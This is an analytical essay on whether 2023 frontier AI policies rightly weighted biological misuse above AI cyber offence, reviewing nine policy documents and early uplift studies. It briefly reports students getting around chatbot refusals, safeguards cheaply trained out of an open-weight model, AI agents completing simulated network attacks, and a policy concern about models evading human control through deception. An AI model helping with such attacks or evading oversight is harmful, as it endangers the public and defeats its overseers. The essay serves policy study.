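# Biological misuse and AI cyberattack in the frontier AI policy of 2023: which deserved more weight

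## The two kinds of misuse and what it means to give one more weight

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2023 governments and AI companies wrote the first policies for these models and named biological misuse and AI cyber offence among the main dangers. Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. Biological misuse is using AI to help obtain, make, modify or release a pathogen or toxin as a weapon. AI cyber offence is using AI to find and exploit flaws in software, to break into computer systems, or to steal, extort or disrupt once inside. People still disagree about which of the two deserved more weight, meaning more priority in what the policies required and funded.

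The question is harder than it looks because cyber harm came first. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the operation two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Reports of biological misuse outside research came later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that in five of the cases, users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The New York Times noted in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that earlier examples had generally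 come from research settings.

Common harms nearly always show up before rare ones, whatever their size, so a few years without a catastrophic biological attack do not show that the policies of 2023 worried about the wrong thing. Suppose the chance of such an attack were 1 percent a year. Three years would then pass without one about 97 percent of the time, so three quiet years tell us very little about whether the 1 percent was right. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen constantly and leave records. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a wrong estimate of cyber risk can be corrected against breach reports and lists of known software flaws, whereas the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. The record alone cannot tell us whether such attacks are a real but rare risk or are simply too hard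 for almost anyone to carry out.

### What a cyberattacker has to do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyberattack as a chain of stages. The attackers gather information about possible targets and pick one. They look for a weakness, prepare their tools and use the weakness to get in. Then they keep their access long enough to achieve their goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

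All of this can happen on computers. Attackers often deceive a person along the way, but they do that by computer too, for instance with a fake email that asks for a password. An attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails, and can often try another way in. If a fake email has a 20 percent chance of working and a software flaw has an independent 10 percent chance, an attacker who tries both gets in 28 percent of the time.

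Four terms recur in any account of these attacks, and an online shop can serve as the example for all of them.

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The shop's order page might show a customer's address to anyone who changes one number in the page's web address.
- An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. Here it would be a short program that tries every number and saves the addresses.
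- A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know of. If the firm that wrote the order page has never heard of the flaw, it has had no chance to repair it.
- An AI agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks by itself with software tools. Told to test the shop's security, an agent might look through the site, notice the numbered pages, write the program and run it, with nobody guiding it between steps.

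Agents matter because skilled human labour has limited how many attacks can happen. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish, and that people were still stepping in at the critical decisions. Two months later, according to Anterola and colleagues, two new models had each completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in some of their test runs.

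AI help matters more at some stages of a cyberattack than at others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes looking for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. Removing a bottleneck can open an attack to people who could not have managed it before, while making an easy stage easier changes little.

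### What a biological attacker has to do

A biological attack also starts with information, but it then requires physical work. In outline, the attacker has to plan, obtain materials, carry out laboratory work, prepare the result for use, release it, and avoid detection throughout. Anterola and colleagues divide this process into six stages, while *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for biology, divides it into seven, starting with the intention to attack.

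The barriers differ by stage. Planning mostly requires information, which a chatbot can supply. Obtaining materials and releasing a weapon are physical tasks. Much of the laboratory work in between depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire only by doing the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that better information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or dangerous materials.

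A little arithmetic shows why this matters. The attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing a stage once the earlier ones are done. Take an invented attacker with a 50 percent chance of planning well and a 10 percent chance at each of three later stages. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000. An AI model that makes the planning perfect only raises it to 1 in 1,000. If the model also doubles the chance at each later stage, to 20 percent, the result is 1 in 125.

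Much of the dispute about AI and biology is over which of those two cases is closer to the truth. *The Case for ESM3* reports the claim by Peppin and colleagues that a biological AI tool adds to real-world risk only if it can affect the chain on its own. It contrasts this with the work of Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions about how attackers and attacks are distributed, easing several steps raises the chance of success by effectively shortening the chain. Anterola and colleagues add two reasons for caution about the reassuring case. Some physical stages have alternative routes, so treating each as a single obstacle understates the risk. They also judge that specialised design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening the barriers that remain.

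The multiplication also applies to cyberattacks. But an AI agent can in principle take part in every stage of a cyberattack, while a chatbot can only advise a person in a laboratory.

Defenders can also intervene at the physical stages, independently of any AI model. One way is DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. A supplier might, for example, hold an order that matches part of a dangerous virus until the buyer shows that a recognised laboratory needs it. The US health department first issued guidance on this in 2010. The later version, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, extends to customers and to makers of benchtop synthesis machines, but it only makes recommendations. In 2026, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* was still asking US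 legislators to make screening compulsory.

### Uplift, thresholds and expected harm

Neither chain shows how much difference an AI model makes. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. If beginners with a search engine complete two steps of a harmless laboratory exercise, and similar beginners with an AI model complete four, the model has doubled the number of steps they can complete.

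How much danger a model seems to add depends on what it is compared with. In the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed year keeps a slow rise in danger visible, because a comparison with today's tools would make each new model look like a small addition to the last. But the comparison becomes less realistic as the fixed year recedes.

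Companies write uplift into policy as capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In their thresholds for biology, companies agree mainly on one concern, help to people with little scientific training. The Frontier Model Forum finds two for cyber: help to non-experts, and attacks that a model can run from start to finish without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign.

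Analysts compare frequent and rare harms using expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of a thousand deaths, the same as an event that is certain to kill a thousand people. Anterola and colleagues also multiply by the number of attempts per year, the factor on which the two risks differ most visibly. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to find defensible numbers for the biological side.

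### Four ways to give a risk weight

Saying that a policy put biology "above" cyberattack can mean at least four things.

The plainest way to give one danger more weight is through wording, by naming it first, giving it more space or describing it in graver terms. Wording is easy to check, but it demands almost nothing of the authors, so it is weak evidence of what they were prepared to do.

Legal thresholds have more force because they set when a duty begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed after 2023, require companies to address catastrophic risks, which the laws define by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many small ones, even though the definition looks neutral between biology and cyber. In the model that Anterola and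 colleagues built, most of the additional cyber harm came from large numbers of small attacks, none of them anywhere near the threshold. They assumed the split between small and large attacks, but the law would leave out the small attacks whatever their share of the harm.

The weight a policy gives to each kind of misuse also shows in the safeguards it triggers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of stronger safeguards in its policy, for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons of this kind. The policy had no such threshold for cyber ability. Anterola and colleagues compare two models of April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classed it as "High" and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos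 Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but the result triggered no safeguards under Anthropic's policy. A company can take precautions that its policy does not require, so a missing trigger is evidence about the policy more than about the company's conduct.

The last way to give a risk more weight is to commit more money and testing to it. Budgets are hard to fake, but the number of tests can mislead because testers do what is feasible. They can let an agent carry out a full attack on a copy of a corporate network, but they can't responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so they often use harmless substitute tasks. Anterola and colleagues find that existing biological tests concentrate on the early, informational stages and that the late stages have no agreed test. A long list of cyber tests may therefore show only that cyber is easier to test.

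These measures can conflict within a single document. Imagine a government policy for AI developers that names cyberattack first, devotes three pages to it and one to biology, and sets aside $30 million for cyber testing and $10 million for biological testing. The policy requires developers to notify the authorities as soon as a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to block that help before release. For cyber, developers must notify the authorities only after an attack has caused a billion dollars in damage, and they need only monitor their users. One reader could accurately cite the wording and funding to show that the policy ranked cyberattack higher, while another could cite the legal thresholds and safeguards to show that it ranked biology higher.

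### Three separate questions

Arguments about the policies of 2023 also tend to run three questions together.

One question is which danger appeared first. The answer is a matter of record, but it depends on what counts as appearing. A model may show an ability in a test long before anyone misuses it, and an attempt that a company blocks differs from an attack that does damage.

A different question is which danger deserved priority on the information available in 2023. Someone who insures a house against fire and then suffers a flood did not necessarily choose badly, because that depends on what they could have known about the flood risk. The 2023 policies should likewise be judged by the evidence their writers had and how they used it. Later events matter only to the extent that they reveal odds a careful person could have seen at the time.

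A policy can pick the right danger and still do little about it, so it also matters which risk the chosen measures suited better. That depends largely on who else needs the ability that a safeguard withholds. Defenders who want to repair vulnerabilities find them with the same skill attackers use, so a model that refuses all such requests can leave systems weaker. Medical researchers likewise need much of the biological knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. Safeguards inside a company's product also lose their effect once an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control, can do the same work. Protection then depends on measures outside the AI model: how quickly people repair their software, for cyberattack, and what DNA suppliers are willing to ship, for biological misuse.

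## What the policy documents of 2023 said about biology and cyberattack

Researchers, companies and governments set out their views on biological misuse and AI cyberattack in nine main documents between May and December 2023. Only one, a US executive order, placed legal duties on AI companies. The others were research papers, company policies, voluntary promises, Senate testimony, a discussion paper and a diplomatic statement. All nine mention both dangers, so this section compares how much attention each danger received beyond a mention.

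### From loose lists to a dated warning

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave cyberattack more prominence than biology. The paper, whose authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to train and release them. The two examples of extreme risk in its summary are offensive cyber capabilities and strong manipulation skills. Its table of nine dangerous capabilities begins with cyber-offence, which includes finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, making good decisions inside a network while avoiding detection, and inserting subtle bugs into code. Biology comes up under the fifth entry, weapons acquisition, where one example is a model that could assemble a bioweapon with human help.

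Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests for anything that could do harm on an extreme scale, which they put at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. They did not call the table a ranking, and their advice on controls was the same whether a model could do such harm through biology or through software.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) put the two in the opposite order. Several people worked on both papers, which is a good reason not to read much into the order of either. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed government regulation of frontier models and gave four examples of abilities that might justify it. The first was allowing a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons. Cyberattack came third, after disinformation, and a shorter list in the introduction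 left cyberattack out.

The wording also set a higher threshold for cyber. A model would need "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm", whereas for weapons it only had to help a non-expert. A footnote may explain the difference. Anderljung and colleagues thought that AI's skill at finding vulnerabilities could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, but they offered no similar reassurance about weapons.

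The same point about defence appears in the promises that seven AI companies made to the White House on 21 July. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team new models more powerful than any then available. Red-teaming means having testers act like attackers to find out what harm they can do with a model. The companies promised "significant attention" to five areas. The first was biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making or using weapons. The second was cyber capabilities, with a caveat that these could also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The document had no such caveat for weapons. The companies made the same promise to test in both areas, but a company that found strong hacking ability in a model had more room to leave it there. In a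 fact sheet quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the White House named "biosecurity and cybersecurity" together among the most significant sources of AI risk.

In these texts, "cybersecurity" can refer to the use of AI for hacking or to the protection of AI companies. The companies used it in the second sense when they promised to invest in cybersecurity so that thieves could not steal their unreleased models. Anthropic's policy and the executive order also contain both meanings, so counting how often the word appears would exaggerate the attention that AI cyber offence received.

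Four days later, the strongest advocate for giving weight to biology, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term, and asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away. He wrote that by then (mid-2025 to mid-2026) AI might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". He listed the fields that worried him as "cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry, and especially biology", which puts cyberattack first but clearly gives biology the most weight.

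Amodei based his warning on six months of work that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He reported that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Anthropic had already trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology.

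Amodei described no comparable study of cyberattack. He wrote only that Anthropic suspected people might be able to misuse AI in similar ways for cyber, chemical and nuclear attacks. His greater emphasis on biology therefore reflected what Anthropic had studied, which is weaker support for a ranking than a study of both dangers would have been. But he recommended to Congress that misuse of biology, cybersystems and radiological materials all get top priority in testing, because of how severe the threats were and how soon they could arrive.

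Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that senators from both parties had concentrated mainly on the warning about biology.

### Company plans and official doubts

In September, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Its example of such a model was one that gives bioweapon-related information that no search engine would find, but too unreliably to be useful. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic gave bioweapons as its only example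 of deliberate misuse.

The ASL-3 threshold applied equally to biological misuse and cyberattack. A model reached it by substantially increasing the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, beyond what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Help with a cyberattack counted if the attack was large enough. The 2023 policy was broader here than the version in force in May 2025, which had no such threshold for cyber ability.

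Anthropic called bioweapons its "first area of effort" and was already developing tests for them with outside experts. It planned to work with specialists on cyber and the other weapons "in the near future", before those risks became substantial. But it could not release a model that reached ASL-3 until experts had red-teamed it for both cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats and failed to get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic expected each topic to need at least many dozens of hours of expert time.

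Anthropic said it had concentrated its tests on the possible catastrophes that it thought "most likely to arise first" and on those for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. The second reason is practical and has no bearing on which danger is worse. The first is a forecast, and later events can count against it only if they are large enough. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The Chinese spying operation that it detected in September 2025 was far below that scale, so it is not evidence against the forecast.

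Like the definition in California's SB 53, this one doesn't name any type of attack, but it excludes most cybercrime. Even a thousand thefts of $10 million each would total only $10 billion, far below the threshold. A cyberattack would have to do something like disable much of a country's power supply to qualify, while a biological attack that started an epidemic could qualify on deaths alone.

Hacking did appear elsewhere in the policy, under a different danger, that of models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for measuring this ability, and some required hacking skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a test server. A model would reach the threshold by completing at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as completing a task. Anthropic published no numerical pass mark for biology, so its most exact public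 test in September 2023 involved cyber ability, although it was designed to measure autonomy.

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) was more doubtful about biology. It appeared in October as a discussion paper for a summit on AI safety, with a note that it did not represent government policy. It concluded that frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks". Criminals were already using AI to write persuasive fake messages and imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. On biology, the paper noted that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained. It was also unclear whether frontier models added anything to what people could do with a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for that. The paper gave cyber about twice as much space as biology.

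The paper was also cautious about cyberattack. Models at the time gave attackers only limited help because they often produced wrong answers. The government did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, though it thought defence might lag at first.

The British paper and Amodei's testimony differ most on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already find through web search. Amodei extrapolated a trend, whereas the British paper assessed what models added at the time. Both could be right, since a model might add little in 2023 and a great deal two years later. But the British paper could cite criminals who were already using AI, and nobody could cite a similar case in biology.

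### The one document with legal force

On 30 October President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which covered everything from immigration to consumer protection. Its rules for the most capable models depended on a new legal term, the dual-use foundation model. This meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that is useful for many purposes. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

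- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

Any one of the three was enough to meet the definition, so cyberattack had the same legal standing as weapons. A model still met the definition if safeguards were added.

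Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their red-teaming. NIST, the federal standards institute, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use, and of any tests on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. A company that had run neither kind of test had no results to report. Biology appears here without the other CBRN weapons, which suggests special concern, but cyber ability comes directly after it.

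The difference between the two dangers was clearest in the size of model that triggered reporting. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Three invented models show the effect:

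| Model | Operations in training | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Model trained mainly on DNA sequences | 2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Model trained mainly on software code | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The code model takes ten times as many operations to train as the DNA model and might be good at hacking, but its developer would not have to report it.

The lower threshold for models trained on DNA is the strongest evidence in any of the nine documents that biology took priority, but it covers less than it seems to. It applied to specialised scientific tools, not to a chatbot that explains laboratory work to a novice, which was much closer to what Amodei had warned about. For general models, the same threshold of 10²⁶ applied whether the concern was biology or hacking. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to leave specialised models to separate, more targeted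 rules, and the lower threshold was in effect such a rule.

Cyberattack had its own reporting rule. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set other criteria, a model met this description if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently powerful computing cluster. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have to check their foreign customers' identities. The legal basis was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

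The main practical measure for biology was DNA synthesis screening. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders and customers. The framework had to include criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and a process for reporting suspicious activity. NIST would work with industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security would stress-test the screening systems and report on them every year.

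Agencies that fund the life sciences were to require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework did not oblige suppliers to screen, so a private buyer with no federal funding could still go to one that checked nothing.

The part of the order on CBRN threats had "a particular focus on biological weapons". Homeland Security was to assess how people might misuse AI to develop such threats and to recommend ways to regulate the models involved. The Defense Department was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Guidelines for releasing government data had to consider both CBRN weapons and autonomous hacking, but when agencies reviewed their data, they had to address only the CBRN risks.

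The cyber provisions were at least as practical, but most of them concerned defence. Regulators had to assess within 90 days, and every year after that, how AI might expose critical infrastructure to failures and attacks. The Treasury had to report on how banks should manage cyber risks from AI. Homeland Security had to add AI guidance to the security guidelines for infrastructure operators, and federal agencies then had to take steps towards making suitable parts compulsory. The Defense Department and Homeland Security each had to run a pilot project that used AI to help find and repair vulnerabilities in government software.

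Neither the biology provisions nor the cyberattack provisions named a sum of money, so they do not show which danger had more money budgeted against it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already launched a contest in August for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

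### Cyberattack named first

Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They warned of serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration contains no thresholds and no measures specific to either danger, so the only difference in how it treats them is that it names cybersecurity first.

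OpenAI also listed cybersecurity first. Its update for the summit listed the risks it intended to track as cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. On 18 December OpenAI (2023) published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* lists nearly the same categories in the same order: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy.

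OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave each model a risk score. OpenAI later explained in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) that it could continue to develop a model only if the score after safeguards was "high" or below. OpenAI stated no separate limit for biology or cyber. In the framework's second version, biological and chemical capabilities moved to the top of the list, ahead of cybersecurity.

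### How real the ranking was

The table shows how the documents score on the four measures of weight. Most had no legal force, so the thresholds column includes proposed thresholds and those that companies set for themselves. "Slightly" marks a score that depends only on the order of a list or on a single phrase.

| Document | Wording | Thresholds | Safeguards | Testing and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
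| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Cyber | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Biology | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| White House commitments, July | Biology, slightly | Equal | Biology, slightly | Equal |
| Amodei, July | Biology, strongly | None | Biology | Biology in work done; equal in proposals |
| Anthropic policy, September | Biology | Equal | Equal | Biology |
| UK government paper, October | Cyber | None | None | None |
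| Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register), October | Biology, slightly | Biology for DNA models; cyber for foreign cloud customers | Mixed | Mixed |
| Bletchley Declaration (UK government), November | Cyber, slightly | None | None | None |
| OpenAI framework, December | Cyber, slightly | Equal | Equal | Equal |

In the first column, biology leads in five documents and cyberattack in four, and several of those leads are slight. The column therefore does not show that biology ranked clearly higher in 2023. The order also varies within documents. The British paper lists cyberattacks first in its summary of misuse but then discusses biology first. The executive order puts CBRN weapons first in its definition but calls for tests from NIST in "cybersecurity and biosecurity".

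Anthropic gave biology more weight than cyberattack. Biology was the only danger for which anyone gave the Senate a date, the first for which Anthropic built tests and the first for which it trained its models to hold back. But Amodei's testimony and the Responsible Scaling Policy came from the same company within two months of each other and drew on the same research, so they are better counted as one judgement than as two.

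The executive order gave biology more weight in its lower threshold for models trained on DNA, its screening of DNA orders and its review of federal data, and gave cyberattack more weight in its cloud reporting rule and its work on critical infrastructure. Biden also needed fewer new measures for cyberattack because he could extend a national emergency declared eight years earlier, while DNA suppliers had until then received only recommendations. The new measures on biology may therefore reflect a gap in existing policy as much as a belief that biology was the greater danger.

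The lighter restrictions on cyber are also poor evidence that policymakers worried about it less. Most biological measures restricted something, such as a model's answers or a supplier's shipments, while most cyber measures helped defenders. The White House commitments expressly allowed companies to leave hacking ability in their models. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so someone who thought cyberattack the greater danger could still have chosen this arrangement.

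The policies of 2023 therefore ranked biology first only in some respects. Anthropic put biology first for tests and safeguards, and the US government set a lower reporting threshold for one kind of specialised biology model. The rules for general-purpose models, which both novices and hackers would use, treated the two dangers nearly equally.

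## What was known in 2023 and what the first tests of 2024 found

In October 2023, the UK government wrote that studies of AI and biology had not yet controlled for web search, which was true of the published research. Several people had shown that chatbots would discuss how to make dangerous viruses, but nobody had published a measurement of how much this helped a person who already had a search engine. The first two studies to measure this came out in January 2024, after governments and companies had written their policies.

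### The evidence on biology in 2023

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dual-use biotechnology can be used for good or harm. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that might start one, outlined how a laboratory could make them from synthetic DNA, and pointed out that some suppliers do not check orders. They also suggested that people without laboratory skills could hire a company that had them. Some chatbots refused some questions, but two groups got around the refusals and the third met none.

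Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their work was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. They based their paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they knew better than most people what to ask, and they could use search engines throughout. The researchers concluded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, but they attributed this mainly to the lack of publicly known viruses that would reliably cause one. The exercise could not test that explanation because it involved no laboratory work.

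A month later Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an account of the research behind Amodei's Senate testimony. The company reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful information out of a version of Claude without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone, and that the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

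Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders could not check them. It also listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Its statement about internet access was therefore expert judgement, not a measurement. Its forecast that the danger might become real within two to three years has been fairly accurate. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed its threshold for weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so.

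*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of a dozen test tubes to officials in a building next to the West Wing of the White House in 2023. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and advice on carrying out an attack.

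Accounts differ on which chatbot was used. According to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt of MIT filled the tubes with help from ChatGPT, and a colleague took them to the White House. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, names Claude. The demonstration went further than the classroom exercise because someone had obtained the materials. But if Dance is right, that person was a genetic engineer who could tell a good answer from a bad one and probably did not need the chatbot. The demonstration is weak evidence of what a novice could do, and it stopped before the laboratory work.

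The last study of the year tested open-weight models. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people one to three hours to plan how to obtain a historical influenza virus. The researchers chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity, so that the exercise would create little danger. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each put the same kinds of question to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. One was the standard version, and further training had removed the other's safeguards.

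The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody got enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to false answers, and the researchers found that someone who could recognise those answers could get through the easiest route in half an hour.

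Gopal and colleagues had good evidence that safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. Removing them had cost about $200, while training the model had cost roughly $5 million. Comparing two versions of a model is the right way to test this, and the finding does not depend on how good Llama 2 was at biology. The finding is more important now that developers have released far more capable open-weight models. The claim that future models would help people cause pandemics had weaker support, because it extrapolated from a model that had not given any of the 17 participants enough help to do so.

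These four pieces of evidence also came from fewer independent sources than it might seem. Esvelt helped design both MIT studies and the White House demonstration. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that the biosecurity firm Anthropic hired for its 150 hours was Gryphon Scientific, where Casagrande was managing director. Both teams had expertise and may well have been right, but officials who heard the same warning from MIT, from Anthropic and at the White House were hearing it from two small groups of people who worked together.

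### The missing control group

Measuring uplift requires comparing a group that has the AI model and the internet with a group that has only the internet. Suppose 6 out of 10 beginners with a chatbot write a workable plan for a harmless laboratory exercise. If 5 out of 10 similar beginners can do it with a search engine, the chatbot has made little difference, but if only 1 can, it has made a large one. The evidence from 2023 provided at best the success rate with a chatbot. Researchers usually assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups are alike. Otherwise, the people with the chatbot might do better because they already knew more biology.

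In June 2023, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* called it "an open question" whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology any better than search engines did, but gave reasons why they might. A chatbot can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and bring up things that the user did not know to ask about. One suggested reason that the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot might have corrected that mistake, whereas a search engine only returns results for what someone types in.

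Gopal and colleagues expected critics to say that the study's participants could have found everything online. They replied that they had never claimed otherwise, but that people use chatbots for information they could find elsewhere because it is easier, and that ease affects what people attempt. This is a reasonable answer, but the study had no control group, which would have shown how much easier a chatbot makes the task.

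By November the warnings went well beyond what had been measured. Two days after Biden signed the executive order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Two weeks later, Semafor reported that there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots raised the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. It quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argued that each step requires different, highly trained specialists, and that AI could not replace what they learn through hands-on work. If she was right, even a large uplift in information might add little to the danger. In the same article, Casagrande said that the models were much better at science than he had expected, which does not contradict her argument about laboratory work.

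### The first controlled studies

RAND, a US research organisation, published the first study with a proper comparison, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, one of which was about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had a chatbot, either "model A" or "model B". The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

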